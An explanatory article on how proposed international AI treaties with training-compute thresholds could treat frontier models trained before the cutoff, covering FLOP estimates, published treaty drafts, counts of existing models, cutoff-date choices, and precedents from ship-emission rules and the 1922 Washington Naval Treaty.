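# Grandfathering frontier AI models trained before a treaty threshold takes effect

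## Compute thresholds and the models that already exceed them

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would ban or license training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have already trained many models that large, so such a treaty needs a rule for them. Negotiators could let the owners keep using these models, require them to apply for permission, or restrict what anyone may do with the models. Lawyers call it "grandfathering" when a rule treats what existed before it more leniently. Grandfathering is especially awkward in an AI treaty because developers in a few leading states own the largest models, while states that lag behind would be promising not to build their own.

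As of December 2026, no treaty sets a threshold for training frontier AI models. The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, opened official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks have not produced a limit on training that binds either country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary on its articles, that gives both countries a veto on its governing council, but they concede that the political will for it is missing.

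### What a threshold counts

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the list can copy and run the model. Training starts with random weights. The developer runs data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications on decimal numbers. One such calculation is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total over all of training is the model's "training compute".

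For language models, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25. The developer knows both inputs before the run starts, which is much of the reason the measure appeals to treaty drafters.

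Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of any real run waiting for data.

Training begins with pre-training, a large run on general data that produces a model able to continue almost any text. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model follow instructions, refuse some requests or operate software. Inference is running the model to answer or act, which doesn't change its weights. If a cap covered only training, the owner of an existing model could keep running it, or publish its weights and make it an open-weight model that anyone can download.

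Drafts differ on how to add up the stages. Scher and colleagues classify any training of an AI created before their agreement enters into force as post-training, which has its own, lower cap. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses a running total in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), so fine-tuning an old model adds to that model's existing total. His method also covers distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The distilled model's total includes the computation that went into its teacher, so a small new model distilled from a very large existing one would have at least as high a total.

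Proposals differ in how they measure compute. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted in 2023, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reading of that definition would leave most of the work uncounted. Negotiators would need a conversion rule, and for models already trained, they could work out in advance whose models each rule would exempt.

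### Why drafts cap computation and not capability

Scher and colleagues' example agreement limits training compute, although a cap on dangerous abilities would be the more natural rule. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion note from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why. Nobody can know what a model is able to do until after it is trained, and by then a dangerous model already exists. A developer can estimate compute beforehand, and an inspector with access to the chips can check it. Compute also tracks cost, although MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP, at the bottom of the range, costs only around a million dollars.

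*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a limit on computation restrains a model even if its faults are unknown, whereas tests for dangerous abilities catch only the dangers somebody thought to test for. The paper would still use broad tests to decide when to lower the limit.

All of these drafters accept that compute is a crude proxy. Better data and algorithms can make a model outperform one trained with more computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster decline. At threefold a year, a model trained today would match one from three years ago that took 27 times as much computation. Two models trained at different times with the same FLOP count can therefore differ greatly in ability, but a threshold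 treats them alike. Post-training and heavy use of inference also improve performance, in ways that researchers understand less well than pre-training.

The main argument for using training compute as a proxy for capability does not apply to existing models. Drafters count FLOP so that they can act before there is a model to test, but existing models can be tested now. MIRI has doubts about current testing because results transfer poorly to real use and testers often fail to elicit everything a model can do, so testing is not an easy alternative. Still, a negotiator who wants to apply the FLOP threshold to existing models needs a separate reason, such as simplicity or fairness to states that have no such models.

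### Thresholds and clauses in the published drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four give a threshold: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's essay, and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues. The table also includes Miotti's earlier treaty draft because its wording on existing models is the harshest of the five.

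| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter rules from (FLOP) | Provision for existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 | 10^21, regulation | No exemption; the ban covers possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, approval and monitoring | Use may continue; further training has its own cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None given | No clause |
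| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Licence for modifications that increase capability |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25, registration | No separate clause; the pause covers new runs, the deployment ban any model above the cap |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a strict limit from Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the original paper mentions it only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny. The paper is a catalogue of enforcement mechanisms, not a treaty text, which probably explains why it does not discuss old models. One of its mechanisms, "model locking", would have chips encrypt the weights during training so that nobody could deploy the model without a key from an oversight body. This would not restrict models whose weights are already stored unencrypted.

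Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above the threshold, but neither it nor the definitions in Article II restrict owning or running a model trained earlier, so the draft permits both by omission. Scher and colleagues explain in the commentary that, by their count, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, and no government can stop people from using a file that is already on their computers. The MIRI note explicitly lists continued use of older models, including those above the threshold, among the agreement's main terms.

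This is workable, but a real treaty should state the permission explicitly. Article I of the same draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A state that uses a very capable old model to help with AI research might be violating that ban. A rival could accuse it of doing so, and Article IV would not settle the dispute.

Grandfathering is also in some tension with the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite to show that states have accepted limits below what they already possess. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The AI draft also sets its limit below the frontier, but it lets everyone keep the models they already have.

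The drafters accept the exemption because MIRI believed in 2025, when it published the thresholds, that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive. Governments have since acted on worries about finished models. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. Anyone who copies the exemption into a later treaty would have to judge again whether that year's models are dangerous.

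At the other extreme, Article II of Miotti's 2023 draft obliges each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian and military purposes alike. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it. From that day, those two states would have to outlaw possession of every model above the threshold, including open-weight models on private machines. The draft contains no mention of existing models and no timetable for withdrawing or deleting them, and it is unclear from the wording whether this omission was deliberate.

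Aguirre's appendixes are inconsistent about existing models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. In the plan's first step, the United States asks companies to stop any "new" training run that might exceed that figure, which leaves finished models alone. A later table of risk tiers prohibits the deployment of any model above the same figure, with no exception for older models, until there is international agreement to lift the cap. The first passage would let a company keep such a model, but the second would bar the company from offering it. The conflict may have gone unresolved because it would affect far fewer models with a cap of 10^27 than with one of 10^24.

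According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence, with no FLOP threshold, for modifying a model to increase its capability. An old model could therefore need a licence as soon as its owner tried to improve it. The separate 10^25 FLOP training licence applies to future training. A policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign organisation that Miotti founded, describes it as a licence for developers "aiming to train" models above that threshold, which excludes a developer that has already finished training.

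Several of these texts provide for changing the thresholds over time. Miotti's 2023 draft has the parties review its limits every year, Aguirre's international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. Each reduction would put previously lawful models over the limit. A clause that protects only models that existed when the treaty began would not help the owners of models trained after that. The parties would therefore have to decide repeatedly how to treat existing models, and a drafter would do well to write the clause with later reductions in mind.

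### Grandfathering and the three treatments

Grandfathering means applying an old or milder rule to what existed before a new rule, while newcomers face the new rule in full. The term comes from voting laws that Oklahoma and several Southern US states adopted around 1900. These laws imposed literacy tests and similar hurdles but exempted men who could vote before about 1867, and their descendants, so the hurdles fell mainly on Black citizens. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in *Guinn v. United States* in 1915.

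In a compute treaty, an existing model is one that meets the treaty's test for having been trained before a cutoff date. Negotiators have three treatments to choose from, and they can combine them:

- Under an exemption, the owner may keep and use the model without meeting the treaty's requirements.
- Under an after-the-fact licence, the owner may keep using the model only if it passes a review.
- Under a constraint, the treaty limits the model's further training, use, copying or transfer, and at the extreme requires its withdrawal.

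Exempting an existing model is the clearest form of grandfathering. Licensing or constraining it counts as grandfathering only to the extent that the terms are milder than those for a new model of the same size. An old model that must pass the same licensing review as new ones is therefore not grandfathered. If new models above the threshold are banned, though, almost any treatment of an old model short of withdrawal is grandfathering.

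### An example with three states

In a hypothetical example, State A's largest model took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, State B's took 5×10^25, and State C's took 5×10^24. The three states sign a treaty that bans new training above 10^25 FLOP and enters into force 18 months after signature.

State A's model is at fifty times the threshold, State B's is at five times, and State C's is at half. A is the leading state and B and C are lagging states, but B, unlike C, has a model that grandfathering would protect.

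With a limit of 10^25, the effect of this treaty depends on which published draft's wording it uses. If the ban covers only training runs, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, A and B can keep using their models and C may not build one to match. If it covers possession and use, as in Miotti's 2023 draft, A and B lose their models, and C has the largest of the three that is still legal. Under Aguirre's risk tiers, A and B could keep the weights in storage but could not deploy the models. A would lose more capability than B, and each would have a reason to watch the other's data centres.

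In the 18 months before the ban applies, State C would cross the threshold with a training run only slightly more than twice the size of its largest so far, and States A and B could train even larger models. Whether any of these late models would count as existing depends on the cutoff date negotiators choose, which may fall before, on or after the day the treaty enters into force. It also depends on whether the qualifying event, which must happen by that date, is the start of training, the end of training or the model's release.

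## Counting the existing models above each proposed threshold

To see whom a clause on existing models would affect, a negotiator needs a list of those models that gives each one's training compute, its developer's home state, and whether its weights are public. The most careful public list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In June 2025 its staff looked for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They found 33, plus 22 that they believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

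Epoch AI began with recent releases from companies known to own enough hardware, such as Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searched benchmark leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. It also checked Chinese leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights. A treaty body could copy this procedure and, unlike Epoch AI, could require developers to answer questions.

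Epoch AI counts a base model once, however many fine-tuned versions of it exist, but a treaty might count each version separately. Under Aguirre's running total, every fine-tune of a model above the threshold would also count, and nobody knows how many fine-tunes of an open-weight model exist. Negotiators would have to say whether they are counting families of models or individual sets of weights. The counts below are all of families.

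### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

If a developer publishes the number of weights and the amount of training data, the estimate is simple multiplication. Meta disclosed both for Llama 3.1-405B, and 6 × 4.05×10^11 weights × 1.56×10^13 tokens gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from the hardware and the length of the run instead:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

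Sometimes a model's training compute can only be estimated from its cost. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI infers from this that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the candidate thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve to models whose compute they know, read off the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score, and take the median across benchmarks. They tested the method on models with known compute by withholding the true figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP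 to train, but the method gave 1.5×10^25. Llama 3 70B took 6.3×10^24, and the method gave 2.0×10^25. Both estimates would have wrongly placed the models above a 10^25 threshold.

The method also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, making newer models look larger than they are. Epoch AI therefore declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on heavy inference. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate and are listed because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

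The count is least certain for models close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Of the 25 models with a numerical compute estimate, 12 lie between 1.0×10^25 and 2.2×10^25, and Epoch AI marks eight of those estimates as low-precision. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24, but Epoch AI assumed at least 10^25 because the model outperforms a predecessor trained with that much compute. Saudi Arabia's only entry, Aramco's Metabrain, has a low-precision estimate of 1.1×10^25, so it is uncertain whether Saudi Arabia has an existing model above the threshold.

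Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives error bands for its wider database of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. A speculative figure of 10^26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3×10^24 to 3×10^27. Outsiders' estimates are good enough to show negotiators roughly how many models a threshold would affect, but the treaty would need the developer's own records to decide whether a particular model is covered.

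### How the list changes with the threshold

The table combines the best available counts. The country split at 10^25 and 10^26 is a tally of Epoch AI's list by developer, with London-based Google DeepMind counted as American.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Existing models | Developers' home states | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 (Scher and colleagues) | At least the US, China, France, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Many |
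| 10^25 | 33 in June 2025, with 22 more possible (Epoch AI) | US 26, China 4, France 2, Saudi Arabia 1 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 2 in June 2025 (Epoch AI) | US 2 | None |
| 10^27 | None firmly established by late 2026 | The US is closest | None |

The list of models above 10^24 FLOP starts in 2021. Epoch AI dates Google's FLAN 137B, at 2×10^24 FLOP, to September 2021 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory in China, to December 2021. The list also includes Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, which has 180 billion weights and took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train on 3.5 trillion tokens. The range of 50 to 100 models may well be too low. Epoch AI warns that counts for thresholds far below the frontier could be four times higher, because databases concentrate on prominent models and miss many smaller ones.

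Several of the best-known open-weight models were trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put China's DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. Both would need grandfathering under a cap of 10^24 but not under a cap of 10^25, which would also let Chinese developers keep training models of DeepSeek-R1's size. China had only four models on the 10^25 list, so a Chinese negotiator's choice between the two caps would mostly affect future training.

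Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 4×10^25 would also change the politics. The largest non-American model on Epoch AI's list, GLM-4-Plus from China's Zhipu AI, is estimated at 3.6×10^25. If the threshold had been 4×10^25 in June 2025, six models with numerical estimates would have remained, all of them American. The eight models without numerical estimates are also American, so the United States would have been the only state known to have any models to grandfather.

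This may have changed somewhat since, but there is no equally careful list for 2026 to check against. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart with data to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The chart measures total compute rather than the number of models, so a French model just over 10^25 would barely register. Still, it gives no reason to think that many more states have joined the top group.

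Raising the threshold also excludes most open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, an older snapshot, almost half of all models above 10^23 FLOP had downloadable weights, but most of those were trained with less than 10^24. Of the 33 models above 10^25, three had public weights when Epoch AI made its list: Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and France's Mistral Large 2. xAI published the weights of Grok-2 that August, which makes four. A high threshold would therefore mostly cover models that a few companies keep on their own servers.

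The count of two models above 10^26 is uncertain. xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, is well above the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5×10^26, but its likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 extends below the threshold, so the true count may have been one. Some of the models without an estimate could also have been above 10^26.

### The largest known run of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used the most training compute of any model that year with a widely reported figure. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times calculation, based on Epoch AI estimates, of "nearly an octillion" operations, or just under 10^27. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26.

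The training hardware allows a rough check. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 2.5×10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the run lasted 100 days and the chips achieved 40% of that peak, the total would be 10^5 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 9×10^26. At 8-bit precision the chips run twice as fast, so the total would be about 1.7×10^27. The duration and efficiency are guesses, and the model could be on either side of the 10^27 cap in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Informal estimates for other 2026 models, including Anthropic's, are slightly above 10^27 and rest on similar guesses.

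If either draft had taken effect when it was written, no existing model would have been above its cap, but that is changing. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Using four times as many chips for the same length of time would bring training compute to roughly 4×10^27 FLOP. If negotiators want a cap of 10^27 FLOP because it avoids the problem of existing models, they probably have months rather than years to agree on it.

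### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Negotiations take time, and the list grows while they last. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast by how much. In April 2025 they started from about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
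| 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They do not extend a curve through past counts. They estimate how much computation the world will spend on training, then divide it into models:

1. Total computation for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed industry analysis (3.4-fold, with three times the weight) and the historical trend in training (6.3-fold).
2. Released models get 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
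3. The largest model of each year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of that year's training budget.
4. The remaining budget follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received, as a group, about ten times as much computation. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of the total.
5. A simulation draws models at random from each size band until the band's budget runs out, with the uncertain inputs varied from one run to the next.

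The shape of the result follows from step 4. If a band of models ten times larger gets ten times the budget, it contains about as many models as the band below. The number of models within a factor of ten of the year's largest therefore stays steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year. But as the largest models grow, more of each year's releases lie above any fixed threshold, so each year of delay before the cutoff date would add more existing models than the year before.

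The weakest inputs are the share of computation that goes to released models and the share that the largest run takes, which both rely heavily on judgement. The data also include only models that are prominent, expensive or widely used, so Kumar and Manning treat their medians as closer to lower bounds, especially for models far below the frontier.

Evidence since April 2025 is mostly indirect. Epoch AI counted about two new models a month above 10^25 during 2024. If that pace had continued from June 2025, there would be nearly 70 today and about 117 by the end of 2028, which is near the bottom of the forecast range. For 10^26, a separate Epoch AI projection gave about 30 models by the start of 2027, which is consistent with a median of 81 two years later. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are now above 10^26, along with the two models from 2025, but no itemised count confirms a total near 30.

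The trends behind the forecast have not all kept pace. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold growth in chip capacity used in the lower of the two growth estimates. The largest single training run has grown more slowly, roughly doubling in compute between Grok-3 in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Developers have also found uses for compute other than training ever-larger models. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it could improve a smaller model faster through post-training. The forecast for 10^25 looks reliable enough for planning, but the forecast for 10^26 is less certain.

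### Models that developers have not released

All of these counts depend on public announcements. Epoch AI's list includes one unreleased model, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but only because Meta announced it during training. Kumar and Manning count only released models in their forecast. A developer may have unannounced large models, such as those it uses only to train smaller ones, versions it judged too dangerous or too expensive to sell, and runs it finished and then abandoned. A state may have military models that it has never acknowledged.

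There is no good estimate of how many such models exist, but the hardware to train them is plentiful. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. A single training run using all of it at 40% of peak would reach 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^27 in about 19 days. Outsiders could not tell from the building's size which models its owner had trained there.

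This hidden group is likely to be larger at lower thresholds. Developers test ideas on smaller models before a major run, and Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the final run. A trial at one-thousandth of the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take about 10^24 FLOP. If the threshold were set at that level, a leading company's discarded experiments could outnumber its products, and each would count as an existing model if the qualifying event were the end of training.

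If a state that lags in AI agreed to exempt "existing models" based on a public list, it would also exempt an unknown number of unreleased ones. Negotiators would therefore need each state to declare its unreleased models, and a way to check that it trained them before the cutoff date. Most of these models are probably in the United States and China, where most of the computing power is.

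## Choosing the cutoff date and the event that counts

Before states can declare their existing models, they have to agree on a cutoff date and on the event that must happen by that date for a model to qualify. "Trained before the treaty takes effect" is an inadequate rule because a frontier training run lasts for months and has no natural end, and a treaty can take effect long after its text is public.

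The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its lower cap for post-training to any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". That sets a clear date, but the draft does not define "created". A lawyer could argue that a model halfway through pre-training on that day has already been created, since its weights are on a disk and can be run. An opposing lawyer could argue that a model is not created until its training ends.

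### Four possible dates

The cutoff could be a date in the past, the day governments announce talks, the day they sign the treaty, or the day it enters into force. The choice matters a lot in the example of States A, B and C, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and 18 months pass between signature and entry into force.

The comparison needs a growth rate. At 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range Epoch AI gave in 2024, 18 months multiplies a state's largest run by 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5. Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold makes the multiplier 5^1.5, or about 11.2. If all three states follow the newer trend, these are the largest models (in FLOP) that each will have finished by each date:

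| Cutoff date | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before signature | 4.5×10^25 | 4.5×10^24 | 4.5×10^23 |
| Announcement of talks, six months before signature | 2.2×10^26 | 2.2×10^25 | 2.2×10^24 |
| Signature | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 5×10^24 |
| Entry into force, 18 months after signature | 5.6×10^27 | 5.6×10^26 | 5.6×10^25 |

Each state stays ten times ahead of the next in every row, but the cutoff date changes where each stands relative to the threshold. Only A has a model to exempt under the earliest date, at 4.5 times the threshold. All three have one under the latest date, and A's is at 560 times the threshold. C passes the threshold about five months after signature.

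C gains an existing model this way but ends up further behind. If the cutoff is signature, C has nothing to exempt, but it may train up to 10^25 FLOP afterwards, which leaves A's best model 50 times larger than C's. If everyone trains until entry into force, A's is 100 times larger. C would be better off if nobody rushed, but it would still join the rush, because if A trains for those 18 months and C does not, A's best model ends up 560 times larger.

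The fivefold trend may be too fast for the largest runs, since the record only about doubled in the 19 months to September 2026. At that pace, A would reach roughly 10^27 FLOP by entry into force, B would reach 10^26, and C would be almost exactly at the threshold. But a deadline gives states a reason to depart from the trend. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak for 18 months perform 1.9×10^26 FLOP. A state with only that many chips could use them all to train one model with 38 times the compute of C's best, or train about 18 models just above the threshold, one after another.

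A cutoff date in the past removes the incentive to rush training before the deadline. Developers could get a later model exempted only by forging evidence of when it was trained, but inspectors would have to judge old logs and files that weren't kept for inspection. States without large models gain most from an early date, because it lets the leading state keep fewer models. In the example, A would lose protection for its 5×10^26 model, which it trained lawfully. That would matter to A only if the treaty also restricted using or possessing such models.

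The date on which talks are announced is public, so it is easy to prove. But the governments planning the talks know the date in advance, and developers in their countries could start or finish training runs before it. Talks can also take a long time. For example, a cutoff at the opening of the US-Chinese talks in May 2024 would treat nearly every frontier model now in use as new.

The signature date is just as easy to prove, but it favours whoever can finish a training run during negotiations. It also has to be the same calendar date for every state. If each state's own signature set its cutoff, a state could stay out, train a large model, and then join with that model protected. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this by using a single date, 1 January 1967.

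Entry into force is the natural cutoff for a lawyer, because the treaty doesn't bind any party before then. It is also the easiest date to manipulate, because it usually depends on when states ratify, and a state could delay ratification until its biggest training run had finished.

### The rush to lay keels in 2015

Shipping offers good evidence of how an industry behaves when it knows such a date in advance. Under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, new ships need "Tier III" engines to sail in certain coastal zones. These engines emit about 76% less nitrogen oxide than the previous standard allowed. The first zones, off North America and in the US Caribbean, apply the rule to ships constructed on or after 1 January 2016. According to ABS (2015), a society that certifies ships, a ship counts as constructed when its builder lays the keel or reaches a similar stage.

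A builder can reach that stage cheaply. *Now you see them*, by the shipping analyst Fray (2019), explains that work on a specific ship must have begun, with at least 50 tonnes or 1% of the structural material in place, whichever is less. In late 2015, yards in China and Japan laid keels for "placeholder" owners and later sold them to real customers. TradeWinds (2016), a shipping newspaper, reported that yards had placed up to 200 orders with themselves for this purpose. Owners ordered 255 container ships in 2015 despite a weak market, and The Maritime Executive's *Record High for Idle Container Ships* attributes many of those orders to the coming limit.

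The keels took years to sell. Fray counted 72 contracts for dry bulk carriers that were dated 2015 but first appeared in a fleet database during 2019. Their combined capacity was more than half that of the genuine new orders in 2019. Nobody knew how many keels were still unsold.

The best figures are in the United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023), which its Environmental Protection Agency prepared for the International Maritime Organization. Of the ships that entered US ports in 2021, 2,150 had keels laid in 2015 and eight had keels laid in 2016. This difference exaggerates the rush, because an owner with both kinds of ship would send the exempt one to the United States and use the other elsewhere. The gap between keel-laying and completion is better evidence. Among the same ships, 20% of those completed in 2015 had keels laid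 at least two years earlier, compared with 529 of the 532 completed in 2017.

The fleet visiting US ports in 2021 was about as young as the 2015 fleet by year of completion, but much older by keel date. Ships with keels from the previous six years made 18% of port calls in 2015 and 5% in 2021, so the cleaner engines were mostly absent. The United States contrasts this with a limit on sulphur in fuel, which covered every ship in the zone regardless of age. Fine particles from heavy ship fuel fell by 79% on average at coastal monitoring sites. The comparison favours the sulphur rule, because a captain can switch fuel far more easily than an engine. Still, the sulphur rule had no cutoff date, so owners could not avoid it by stockpiling old keels.

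A later change to the same convention is relevant to cases where a treaty body lowers its threshold. Under the rule governments wrote in 2008, any ship built from 2016 would have had to meet the Tier III limit in any zone created later. In 2014 they gave each new zone its own, later cutoff. The Baltic and North Sea zones therefore apply the limit only to ships built from 2021. In the United States' view, the amendment deprived those zones of five years of cleaner ships and removed a reason to fit the better engines early.

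An AI treaty that lowers its threshold over time can set a new cutoff date for each reduction or apply the original date to all of them. Suppose the parties start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expect to lower it to 10^25. If the reduction has its own cutoff date, developers have reason to train as many models as they can between the two thresholds before the change. If the original date still applies, they know that any such model may lose its legal status. Keeping the original date discourages stockpiling better, but it also makes every lawful investment less secure, and developers would oppose it.

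### What must have happened by the date

A treaty that accepts the start of training as its qualifying event works like a keel-laying rule for ships. One percent of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak can do in about three days. A developer could begin ten such runs in the last month, stop each one, and resume them as it bought more chips. The developer can use its logs to prove that a run began, but not what the run will become. Engineers can change the data and even enlarge the network partway through, whereas a keel at least limits the size of the ship. Counting the start of training therefore favours whoever has the most spare chips in the final weeks, and most of those chips are in the leading states.

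The end of training is harder to fake, because the developer must already have done the computation. An independent body could hold a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. But developers decide when training ends. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run, and every checkpoint is a working model. A developer short of time can call its latest checkpoint finished, then keep training it afterwards and call that post-training.

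So this event only works with a tight limit on later training. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^23 FLOP, which would cover the last 1% of the compute for a planned run of 10^25 FLOP and only the last 0.01% for a run of 10^27. The end of training would also protect the unreleased models that worry lagging states.

Release is much easier for outsiders to prove, because customers and journalists notice it. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar event, the day a provider places a model on the market. But a release can be nominal, such as a preview for a dozen friendly customers. For models like Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, the drafters would also have to decide whether a developer has "released" a model that its government later forced it to withdraw.

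A release test would also favor commercial developers in a hurry over those that hold a model back out of caution. A developer still checking a model for dangerous abilities would have to release it before the cutoff date or lose the exemption. The surest way to prove release is to publish the weights, which nobody can undo.

A declaration rule makes owners responsible for registering their models. A model is grandfathered only if its owner entered it in the treaty's register by the cutoff date, with its training compute and a fingerprint of its weights. A developer that hides a model loses the right to use it, which gives even secretive owners a reason to come forward. A state with an unacknowledged military model would have to disclose it to keep using it legally.

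The obvious abuse is for owners to register every variant and half-finished run, much as the shipyards did with placeholder keels. The fingerprint limits this, because nobody can calculate one for weights that do not exist yet. As long as the register also bars large amounts of later training, a placeholder entry would protect only the weak model that existed when the entry was made. Declaring finished weights therefore looks like the best of the four events, with release as useful supporting evidence of a model's age.

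### Naming the ships in 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy used a register of this kind when they agreed, at the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, which the treaty calls capital ships. The treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name the 70 ships that the countries could keep. When it took effect, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of almost all their other capital ships, "built or building".

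Unfinished ships were a central issue from the first day of the conference. In his opening address, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers abandon all their building programmes and build no capital ships for ten years. He admitted that they had already spent enormous sums on ships under construction, but argued that if work on those ships continued, rivals would build others to match them and the race would go on. He wanted to count the work already done on unfinished ships as part of each navy's existing strength, so that the sacrifices would be comparable.

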